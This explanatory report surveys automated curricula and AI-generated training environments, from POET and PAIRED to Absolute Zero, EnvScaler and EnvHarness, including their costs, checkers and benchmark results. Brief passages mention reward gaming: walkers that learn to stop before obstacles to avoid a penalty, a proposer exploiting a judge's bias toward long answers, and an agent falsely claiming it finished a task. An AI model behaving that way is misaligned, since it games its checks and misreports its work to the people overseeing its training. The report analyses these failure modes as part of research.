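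The researchers also trained new walkers directly on each of three terrains that POET had invented and solved. The best scores in five attempts were low (17.9, 39.6 and 13.6) because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. A curriculum that made the ground steadily more like the target terrain often worked for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used. The comparison favours POET somewhat, since it had already solved all the target terrains, but it is still good evidence that the most direct curriculum is not always the best.

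POET could vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the ground. As Clune pointed out, it could never invent a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem.

### Mazes that another learner can solve

POET's limits of 50 and 300 were numbers that people had chosen. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a way to set the difficulty without them. In their method, PAIRED, one network designs a maze by placing a start, a goal and some blocks on a grid. Two other networks try to reach the goal: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist. The designer's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret,

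regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with less for longer routes:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks seal off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open grid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too. If it were rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail, it could seal off the goal every time. The designer's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the designer has to find a harder one.

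Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed. The protagonist trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials. One trained against a designer that was trained only to make the protagonist fail solved it in 10%, and one trained on random grids never solved it. On another maze, the PAIRED protagonist succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

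Real regret compares the learner with the best possible player, and the antagonist is only a substitute for that. If a maze is solvable but both networks fail, its estimated regret is zero and the designer has no reason to use it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) combined estimated regret with POET's small changes to existing levels, and trained a single general agent on one desktop graphics card. (Each of POET's main runs had taken ten days on 256 processor cores.)

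*No Regrets* (2024) then found that poor estimates of regret were holding these methods back. In a navigation simulator, choosing levels that the agent solved only some of the time worked better. Average success rates were similar across the methods, but this one did best on the levels that agents found hardest. The only method that matched it ranked levels by the agent's failure rate and used perfect information about which levels were solvable. Without that information, it did badly because it kept choosing impossible levels.

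### DeepMind's XLand

DeepMind tried similar ideas on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built XLand, a three-dimensional world that a program assembles from ready-made tiles, ramps and coloured objects. The program also generates goals by combining simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" and "be near a yellow sphere". Other players may have conflicting goals.

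Most random tasks were too easy or too hard, so the system tried each one ten times before using it. It kept a task if the agent rarely scored very well but usually beat a player that pressed buttons at random, and if that random player did poorly. The thresholds for these tests changed during training. Without this selection, the agent's score on its weaker tasks was about 65% lower.

The agent trained on 700,000 games. Of the 11,746 test tasks, it then scored in every one that a person could do. It could also play simple versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never practised. But scoring only required satisfying the goal for at least one moment, so the results are better evidence of the agent's breadth than of its skill.

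*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) described a successor called AdA. DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, so that the agent had to experiment. AdA trained on tasks chosen from a pool of 25 billion, and both automatic methods of choosing them clearly beat random choice. Training from this pool also gave better results than using one of 200 million tasks.

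On 30 new tasks written by people, AdA improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players did. But it failed one task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly any chance to learn this from its 25 billion tasks.

These agents stayed inside their simulators, but the practice of choosing tasks by difficulty later spread to language models.

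### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, and earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average reward is p. A pass is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance, p(1 − p), is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero.

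The variance matters because GRPO learns from differences between rollouts. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes that the average squared advantage is proportional to it. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, as in the original rule, the average size of an advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), according to *Actor-Curator* (2026). Both measures are highest at 0.5:

| Pass rate | Variance | Average advantage, original rule | Chance that 64 rollouts include a pass and a failure |
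|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 99.9% |

A task with a 2% pass rate is usable, but the laboratory would get about one success for every 50 rollouts it paid for.

*Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) adjusts difficulty during training to reach a chosen success rate, and got its best results at a 50% target. But if a model always solves one question and never solves a similar one, a program that predicts difficulty might predict a 50% pass rate for both, although neither would teach the model anything. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) avoids this by predicting how much the rewards will vary instead of how often the model will succeed.

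The formula also describes only the next update. A task that a model solves half the time may soon become too easy, while one it solves 10% of the time can remain useful for much longer. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that, for this reason, the hardest examples produced the largest gains. But hard examples help only if the model sometimes solves them. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on hard problems lowered the average scores of three models by 1.1 to 11.2 points compared with training on all the problems. Training only on problems of medium difficulty raised them by only 0.5 to 1.0 points.

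Small models can even do better on hard problems after practising only easier ones than after practising hard ones as well. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the three easiest levels of the MATH problems, and it solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% for a copy trained on all five levels. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) similarly found that a moderately harder stage of training helped, while a still harder one hurt.

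High variance also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. If the task is to guess a coin toss, the pass rate stays at 50% forever. An algorithm that chose tasks only by variance would rank this task highest.

### A language model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model invent programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise is based on a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

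A proposed exercise goes through these steps:

1. The model sees some of its earlier exercises and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program, which must finish without errors and avoid certain unsafe functions. Python then runs it again to check that the output is the same.
3. The model tries to solve the exercise several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and also for proposing a suitable exercise.

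The proposer's reward is the share of the model's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. With eight attempts, an exercise that the model solves once earns 0.875, and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward therefore favours the hardest exercises that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The single success proves that a solution exists, which is the antagonist's role in PAIRED. *SPICE* (2025), another self-play method, compared several rewards for the proposer and got better results with one that peaks at a pass rate of 50%.

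Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The general version's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4, and the coding version's rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although neither had practised mathematics. Their coding scores rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. The coding version averaged 50.4 across both subjects, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on human-written problems.

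The result is impressive for a model that wrote all its own exercises, but models trained on human-written problems did better in mathematics. The model that scored 48.6 overall had trained on 57,000 such problems and scored 41.6 in mathematics. Another had trained on 484,000 and scored 45.8.

Much of the improvement may also have come from knowledge that Qwen already had. *When Domains Interact* found that practice in almost any subject raised a later Qwen model's mathematics scores. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which started much weaker at mathematics, its score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8.

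Learning to invent better exercises contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises, not to propose them, its overall score fell by 1.4 points. The score fell further when the model was not shown its earlier exercises, with a drop of about 5 points in mathematics, perhaps because the new exercises were less varied.

### Plateaus and false variety

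Self-play can continue for a long time in Go because a better opponent is automatically a harder task and the rules always decide who won. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play in language models, by contrast, often collapses after early gains, and attributes this to what it calls a diversity illusion. The exercises in each batch may differ from one another while the model keeps returning to types it used several rounds earlier. Or the wording may change while the skill stays the same. For example, a question about two trains and another about two taps filling a bath can both require adding rates.

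*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that progress stalled early and that the usual measures of variety did not detect the problem. Its experiments used R-Zero, in which one copy of a model, the proposer, writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. R-Zero judges questions by how much the solver's answers agree with one another, with no outside check like Python. The proposer can therefore earn rewards without learning what makes a question hard. A muddled question might produce as much disagreement as a difficult one, much like the coin toss.

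An outside checker removes only some of these exercises. Absolute Zero rejects a program that gives different outputs when Python runs it twice, which rules out most programs with random output. But a program could scramble its input through a long calculation and return a single 0 or 1. The model might guess the answer half the time but learn little from it.

Self-play is harder still to check when the tasks have no single right answer. *SCOPE* (2026) scores answers to such tasks with rubrics, keeps tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8, and gives the proposer the highest reward for an average of 0.5. This rule is weaker than the one for pass-or-fail tasks, because the variance of rubric scores with average μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ) but can be much lower. For example, eight answers that each meet half the criteria have an average score of 0.5 and no variance. Self-play may also teach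 the proposer to write tasks that exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers.

The evidence of early plateaus comes mostly from small models. R-Zero used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In Absolute Zero, the overall gain grew from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters to more than 13 for one with 14 billion. Only the smallest model seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it practised. DeepSeek's far larger model also writes tasks, but other agents check them, so its success is better evidence for automated task writing with many checks than for a model teaching itself.

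### What people still supply

None of these systems began with nothing:

| System | Possible tasks | Checker | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Five measurements of steps, stumps, gaps and roughness | A score for distance and posture, with a penalty for falling | Untrained |
| PAIRED's mazes | Positions on a grid | Whether the agent reaches the goal | Untrained |
| XLand and AdA | Tiles, objects, relations and, for AdA, hidden rules | A program that tests whether the goal is met | Untrained |
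| Absolute Zero | Python programs and three kinds of question | Python | Pretrained on human text and code |
| R-Zero | Reasoning questions in ordinary language | Agreement among the solver's own answers | Pretrained on human text |

A laboratory can reuse a pretrained model for every subject, but people have to define the possible tasks and supply a checker once for each domain. DeepMind's designers wrote XLand's relations and tiles once, and a program turned them into billions of tasks. Absolute Zero's checker took even less work, because Python already existed.

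A laboratory incurs the cost again when it wants to train an agent for a different kind of work. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* distinguishes new tasks, which change the goal or starting position, from new environments, which change the agent's available actions, their effects, or what it observes. Two environments count as the same if an agent could not tell them apart by acting in them, even if their code differs. By this standard, PAIRED and Absolute Zero produce only new tasks. AdA's hidden rules change how its world behaves, but only in ways its designers allowed for.

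A program that generates bank reconciliations, for example, could adjust the number of errors until the model finds them all about half the time. But payroll has its own rules about tax, holidays and overtime, so someone would need to build another generator and checker. Self-play would not supply a reliable checker for tasks that lack one, such as an auditor's judgement about bad debts.

These experiments therefore support the purchasable-input view in domains with exact checks, since a laboratory pays for each domain instead of for each task. How often it has to pay depends on how widely each checker applies. Python can check any work that people can express as an exact calculation, and Absolute Zero improved at mathematics without a mathematics checker. A checker for payroll rules has a much narrower use, but turning the rules into a simulator with tests is mostly programming, which language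 models can increasingly do.

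## Experiments with environments written by language models

A payroll checker would be cheap to build if a language model could write it, along with the payroll program, the employee records and the tasks. In 2026, researchers published several systems that use language models to build environments this way. Most build small business applications, such as an online shop, in which an agent looks up and changes records by calling software functions known as tools.

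### How EnvScaler builds an environment

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, describe a system that starts from tasks other researchers had collected to teach models to use tools. Suppose one of those tasks is to cancel an order from an online shop. EnvScaler turns it into an environment in four stages:

1. A language model checks that the task involves a particular application with records that can change, and describes that application (here, a shop's order desk). Software removes descriptions that are nearly the same as others.
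2. The model lists the records the application keeps, its rules (nobody can cancel an order that has shipped) and its tools (find an order, cancel an order).
3. The model writes the code for each tool, and software joins the pieces into one Python program.
4. One model calls the tools 100 times without seeing the code, sometimes with bad requests such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code, looks at what changed and judges each call. Song and colleagues discard the environment if fewer than 85% of the calls behave properly.

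This produced 191 environments with an average of 19 tools each. The model then fills each environment with starting data and writes tasks to suit the data, since an agent can only cancel an order that exists. For each task, it writes a checklist and turns each item into a function that checks the final records and returns true or false. The reward is the share of functions that return true. Suppose the task is to cancel two orders, leave a third unchanged and refund the customer. An agent that omits only the refund passes three of four checks and gets a reward of 0.75. The agent can use the tools in any order, because the functions check only the final records.

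Song and colleagues made about 7,000 of these scenarios. In a small batch, environments cost an average of $1.02 each and scenarios about 6 cents each. At those rates, the whole collection would have cost around $640, not counting the researchers' work. Laboratories usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, so 7,000 tasks would cost them between $1.4 million and $14 million, though they would presumably expect much more from each task.

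The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models. Each first imitated about 9,000 attempts by a larger Qwen3 model in 140 of the environments, then practised with reinforcement learning in the other 51. The tests were three benchmarks that other researchers had built:

| Model size (parameters) | BFCL: tool use over several requests | Tau-Bench: customer service | ACEBench: agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
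| 1.7 billion | 9.8 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 16.3 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| 4 billion | 25.4 → 38.0 | 33.4 → 41.1 | 55.3 → 70.6 |
| 8 billion | 28.9 → 41.9 | 38.2 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 72.5 |

Some of this improvement came from copying a stronger model, but reinforcement learning alone still raised the largest model's BFCL score from 28.9 to 37.6. Similarity to the test also seems to have mattered little, since training on the half of the environments most similar to BFCL's worked about as well as training on the least similar half.

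### What other pipelines start from

For *ASTRA* (2026), developers at the Chinese property platform Beike collected documentation for 19,036 tools. A model then worked out which tools could follow one another and wrote tasks that needed several in a row. Agents' attempts at these tasks became worked examples for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, ASTRA instead splits a hard question into smaller ones. To find out which of two suppliers is nearer to a warehouse, for example, an agent needs three addresses and two distances. Each lookup becomes a small program with a known result, so software can check every step. The reward also favours agents that make few unnecessary tool calls.

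SWE-smith installs a real code repository whose tests pass, then changes the code until at least one test fails (Zhang, 2026, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*). The task is to fix the program, and the failing test grades the fix. One repository can yield hundreds of bugs. The language model only has to introduce the bugs, because programmers already wrote the program and the tests. This makes the grader fairly trustworthy, although deliberate bugs may differ from the ones programmers introduce by accident.

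Website generators work in different ways. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues), a June 2026 survey, VeriEnv copies real websites, while InfiniteWeb creates working sites from short specifications, along with tasks and graders. AutoWebWorld describes a site as a fixed set of states and the moves between them, so software can list the routes to a goal and check them. The buttons on a copied or invented site may still do little. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* counts InfiniteWeb as a source of new tasks but not new environments, because InfiniteWeb checks only the page elements and paths that its own tasks need.

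In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the names of 100 popular internet domains and had it generate 1,000 applications, each with a database and ten tasks, for about 57 cents an application. But GPT-5 had already learned from human text how shops and travel agencies work.

| Pipeline | Starting material | What the pipeline adds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Working code and its tests | Bugs |
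| VeriEnv | Real websites | Copies of them |
| ASTRA | Tool documentation, questions and reference texts | Tasks, small programs and checks |
| EnvScaler | Existing tasks | Applications, data, new tasks and checks |
| Agent World Model | 100 domain names | Applications, data, tasks and checks |

Li and colleagues describe a general trend from reusing existing tasks, to copying real systems, to inventing environments from scratch. Each step gives the generator more freedom but requires more checking, because less of the result comes from something people have already gotten to work.

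### Results on other people's tests

Wang and colleagues later retested EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model, as did *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The *Agent-World* team works at Renmin University and the ByteDance Seed laboratory and includes several of EnvScaler's authors. Both teams also tested the model from *Agent World Model*, and all the models started as Qwen3-8B. The teams used different versions of the BFCL benchmark, so only scores within a column are comparable.

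| Training | Customer service (Wang) | Customer service (Dong) | BFCL v3 (Wang) | BFCL v4 (Dong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 26.2 | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| EnvScaler | 39.4 | 37.9 | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| Agent World Model | 33.5 | 34.4 | 65.9 | 40.0 |

The customer-service gains are very similar in both sets of tests, which is good evidence that they are real. The BFCL results conflict. Wang and colleagues found that EnvScaler's training seriously harmed performance and their own helped a lot, while Dong and colleagues found that EnvScaler helped and Agent World Model made no difference. The test format may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues made every model reach its tools through two general-purpose functions, and the untrained model scored 59.6 on one group of simple calls, compared with 90.2 in Dong and colleagues' tests. A model trained to use this format would have had an advantage.

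The gains from Agent World Model also came mostly on easy problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the BFCL tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

Models can improve much more on a pipeline's own tasks than on human-made benchmarks. Zhang cites Endless Terminals, which generates command-line tasks. Models improved greatly on held-out tasks from the same generator, but they improved little on the human-made benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 unless they had first imitated worked examples. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady gains as the number of generated apps grows and suggests that developers could continue the trend by generating more. But those gains were measured on generated test tasks, so they are weak evidence about performance on real apps.

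Training on synthetic tasks can also help models solve problems written by people. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, a small Llama model trained on synthetic exercises solved more programming contest problems within ten tries than a copy trained on real contest problems. The same exercises also improved its mathematics.

### Broken programs and unreliable checks

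Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from their own collection, Agent World Model, and 100 from EnvScaler. The models found bugs in 74% to 88% of them. Many of these bugs affected only unusual requests, but some made tasks impossible. According to the inspections, bugs blocked 47% or 57% of EnvScaler's tasks, depending on the model, and 12% or 14% of Agent World Model's.

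Those figures come from a competitor, but EnvScaler's 85% threshold makes them plausible. If 15% of calls went wrong at random, a task that took ten calls would run without a fault 0.85^10 ≈ 20% of the time. Real faults tend to cluster in a few tools, so the actual figure should be higher. EnvScaler's models may have improved anyway because its reward lets an agent earn partial credit on a task it can't finish.

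A blocked task costs only a few cents to write, but training on it could cost about $2,400 in compute, by Mechanize's estimate. The usual remedy is to generate more tasks than needed and test them before training. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four methods of generating environments each needed between 194 and 210 candidates to produce 100 that passed. Endless Terminals has a strong model try each task 16 times and drops those the model never solves, which removes about half of the tasks that reach this stage. Like DeepSeek's filter, this discards some sound tasks.

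Programs that crash are easier to repair. Wang and colleagues sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction, up to five times, and found that most components needed only one attempt. But a program can run and still be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the environments, 99% of the programs ran, yet the inspector found bugs in 89% of the environments. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are now more than a year old, so current models probably make fewer mistakes.

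A faulty check is harder to notice than a crash. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to score attempts, using the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Grader used in training | BFCL v3 | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the attempt | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| Code that compares the database before and after | 60.0 | 29.6 |
| A language model that also sees the code's findings | 65.9 | 33.5 |

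The code can detect what changed in the database but can mark a good attempt as failed because of a bug elsewhere in the environment. A judge that reads only the attempt may accept an agent's false claim to have finished. Combining the two worked best and cost about $1.80 per training step.

Dong and colleagues instead keep a task only if an agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts. This removes many impossible tasks, but a model can easily make the same mistake twice.

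### Realism and variety

An environment can run perfectly and still be unrealistic. A generated payroll program might calculate holiday pay consistently by a rule that no employer uses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments may differ from real businesses and that the environments leave out slow connections and the errors real systems produce. ASTRA makes simulated tools fail 20% of the time when it collects worked examples, so that the examples show models how agents deal with failures. Dong and colleagues go further by building databases from web material and basing tools on descriptions of real services. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works, but methods for measuring its realism, difficulty and variety are at an early stage.

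The variety of these environments is also easy to overestimate. Wang and colleagues removed similar scenarios, limited the number in each category, and found no duplicated functions across environments. But all 1,000 applications have the same basic form, a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The collection has no web browsing, no conversations with customers and no requests that an agent should refuse. The last omission seems to have hurt the 8-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCL that tests whether a model avoids inventing tool calls. Wang and colleagues think the score fell because their reward always encouraged tool use.

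An expert who knows how a hospital or a customs office works could still be valuable at this stage by describing a kind of work that the generator would otherwise miss.

### How many environments help

The number of environments matters a great deal at first:

| Study | Environments | Result on outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| *EnvScaler* | 0 to 140 | Fastest gains up to 20, slower gains after that |
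| *Agent World Model* | 10, 100 and 526 | Severe losses at 10, large gains at 100, further gains at 526 |
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 | Average score rises from 18.4 to 38.5, with smaller gains after 500 |

The losses with ten environments probably occurred because the model learned the quirks of those ten. The curves do not all flatten at the same point, partly because the studies used different training methods. In EnvScaler's experiment, the models only imitated worked examples, and larger sets of environments also came with more examples. In *Agent-World*, the score at zero environments is that of the original Qwen3-8B, and training began with 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model, so some of the early rise may come from imitating that model.

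*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so this is poor evidence that returns were diminishing.

Gains seem to continue for longer with environments built from software repositories. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes daVinci-Env, a collection of more than 45,000 environments built from over 10,000 repositories. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. A laboratory can keep improving scores this way, but each gain of the same size requires twice as much new data as the one before.

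Dong and colleagues also tried choosing the additions more carefully. They tested an agent on new tasks, had a model diagnose its failures, generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses and retrained the agent. On a benchmark of database work, their 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 29.5 to 36.3 after one round and 38.1 after a second. The same procedure raised the score of EnvScaler's model from 9.5 to 13.9 and then 15.1. The second round helped much less in both cases.

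### Adapting environments that people built

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the original environment but changes how the agent interacts with it. In the main example, an agent in a simulated house has to put a clean mug on a desk. One change hides the mug in a closed drawer before the agent starts, so the agent has to search for it. Another shortens the description of the room, and a third adds a second job, such as heating a potato. The environment's own checker still decides whether the original task succeeded, which avoids most of the problems with generated checks.

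A language model chooses each change by watching the agent attempt a task and identifying a weakness. It writes the change, tests it on new attempts, and revises or rejects it if the task is then too easy or impossible. For example, if a programming agent submits repairs without testing them, the model can change the environment to block every submission until the agent has run the tests.

Huang and colleagues compared these adapted environments with the originals and with SWE-smith's on separate tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every method had the same number of environments, and Gemini 3.5 Flash both served as the agent and designed the changes.

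| Source of experience | Main comparison, % solved | With 300 environments, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | – |
| Original environments | 49.9 | 52.1 |
| SWE-smith | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| EnvHarness | 52.6 | 54.8 |

The differences are modest. In the main comparison, EnvHarness leads the original environments by 2.7 points, about the same as the standard deviation between repeated runs. EnvHarness also uses more compute for the same number of environments, because it makes extra attempts to diagnose the agent and test each change.

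More importantly, none of this training changed Gemini's weights. The system extracted short notes from the agent's attempts, such as advice to run the relevant tests before and after a repair, and gave them to the same model on later tasks. After 300 environments, the agent had only 15 notes. The curves for original and generated environments may flatten only because further attempts yield few new notes. Training a model's weights on thousands of SWE-smith bugs could still teach it much that wouldn't fit in 15 notes. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that generated environments stop being useful for reinforcement learning.

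Huang and colleagues did update weights in two simpler settings, the simulated house and an online shop, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Compared with training on the original environments, training on adapted ones raised success on familiar kinds of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds from 89.6% to 88.8%. In the shop, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. They did not include generated environments in these comparisons.

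EnvHarness still needs someone to build a good environment and checker first, but it could make that work useful for longer. When a task became too easy, a laboratory could make it harder instead of retiring it. This fits the purchasable-input view, since each hour of expert work would support more training.

### How far laboratories have handed over the work

The 2026 reports from Xiaomi and DeepSeek fit fairly well with the gradual handover that Greenblatt expected in 2025. In these reports, agents write tasks and environments, but people still design the process and supply examples of real work.

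The research systems have gone further in one respect, since Agent World Model needs little human input beyond a list of names. But researchers still designed the sequence of steps, chose the form of every application and decided how to combine the graders. ByteDance staff helped write *Agent-World* and Google Cloud staff helped write *EnvHarness*, but neither paper reports that its method trained the company's flagship models. *Agent-World* built its environments with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and used them to train models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

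Models can now write a simple database application for about a dollar, but these pipelines still provide no reliable check on work such as an auditor's judgement about bad debts. If Greenblatt is right, models will first help experts with that kind of work, for instance by drafting cases for an auditor to correct, and laboratories will keep paying for the corrections for some time.
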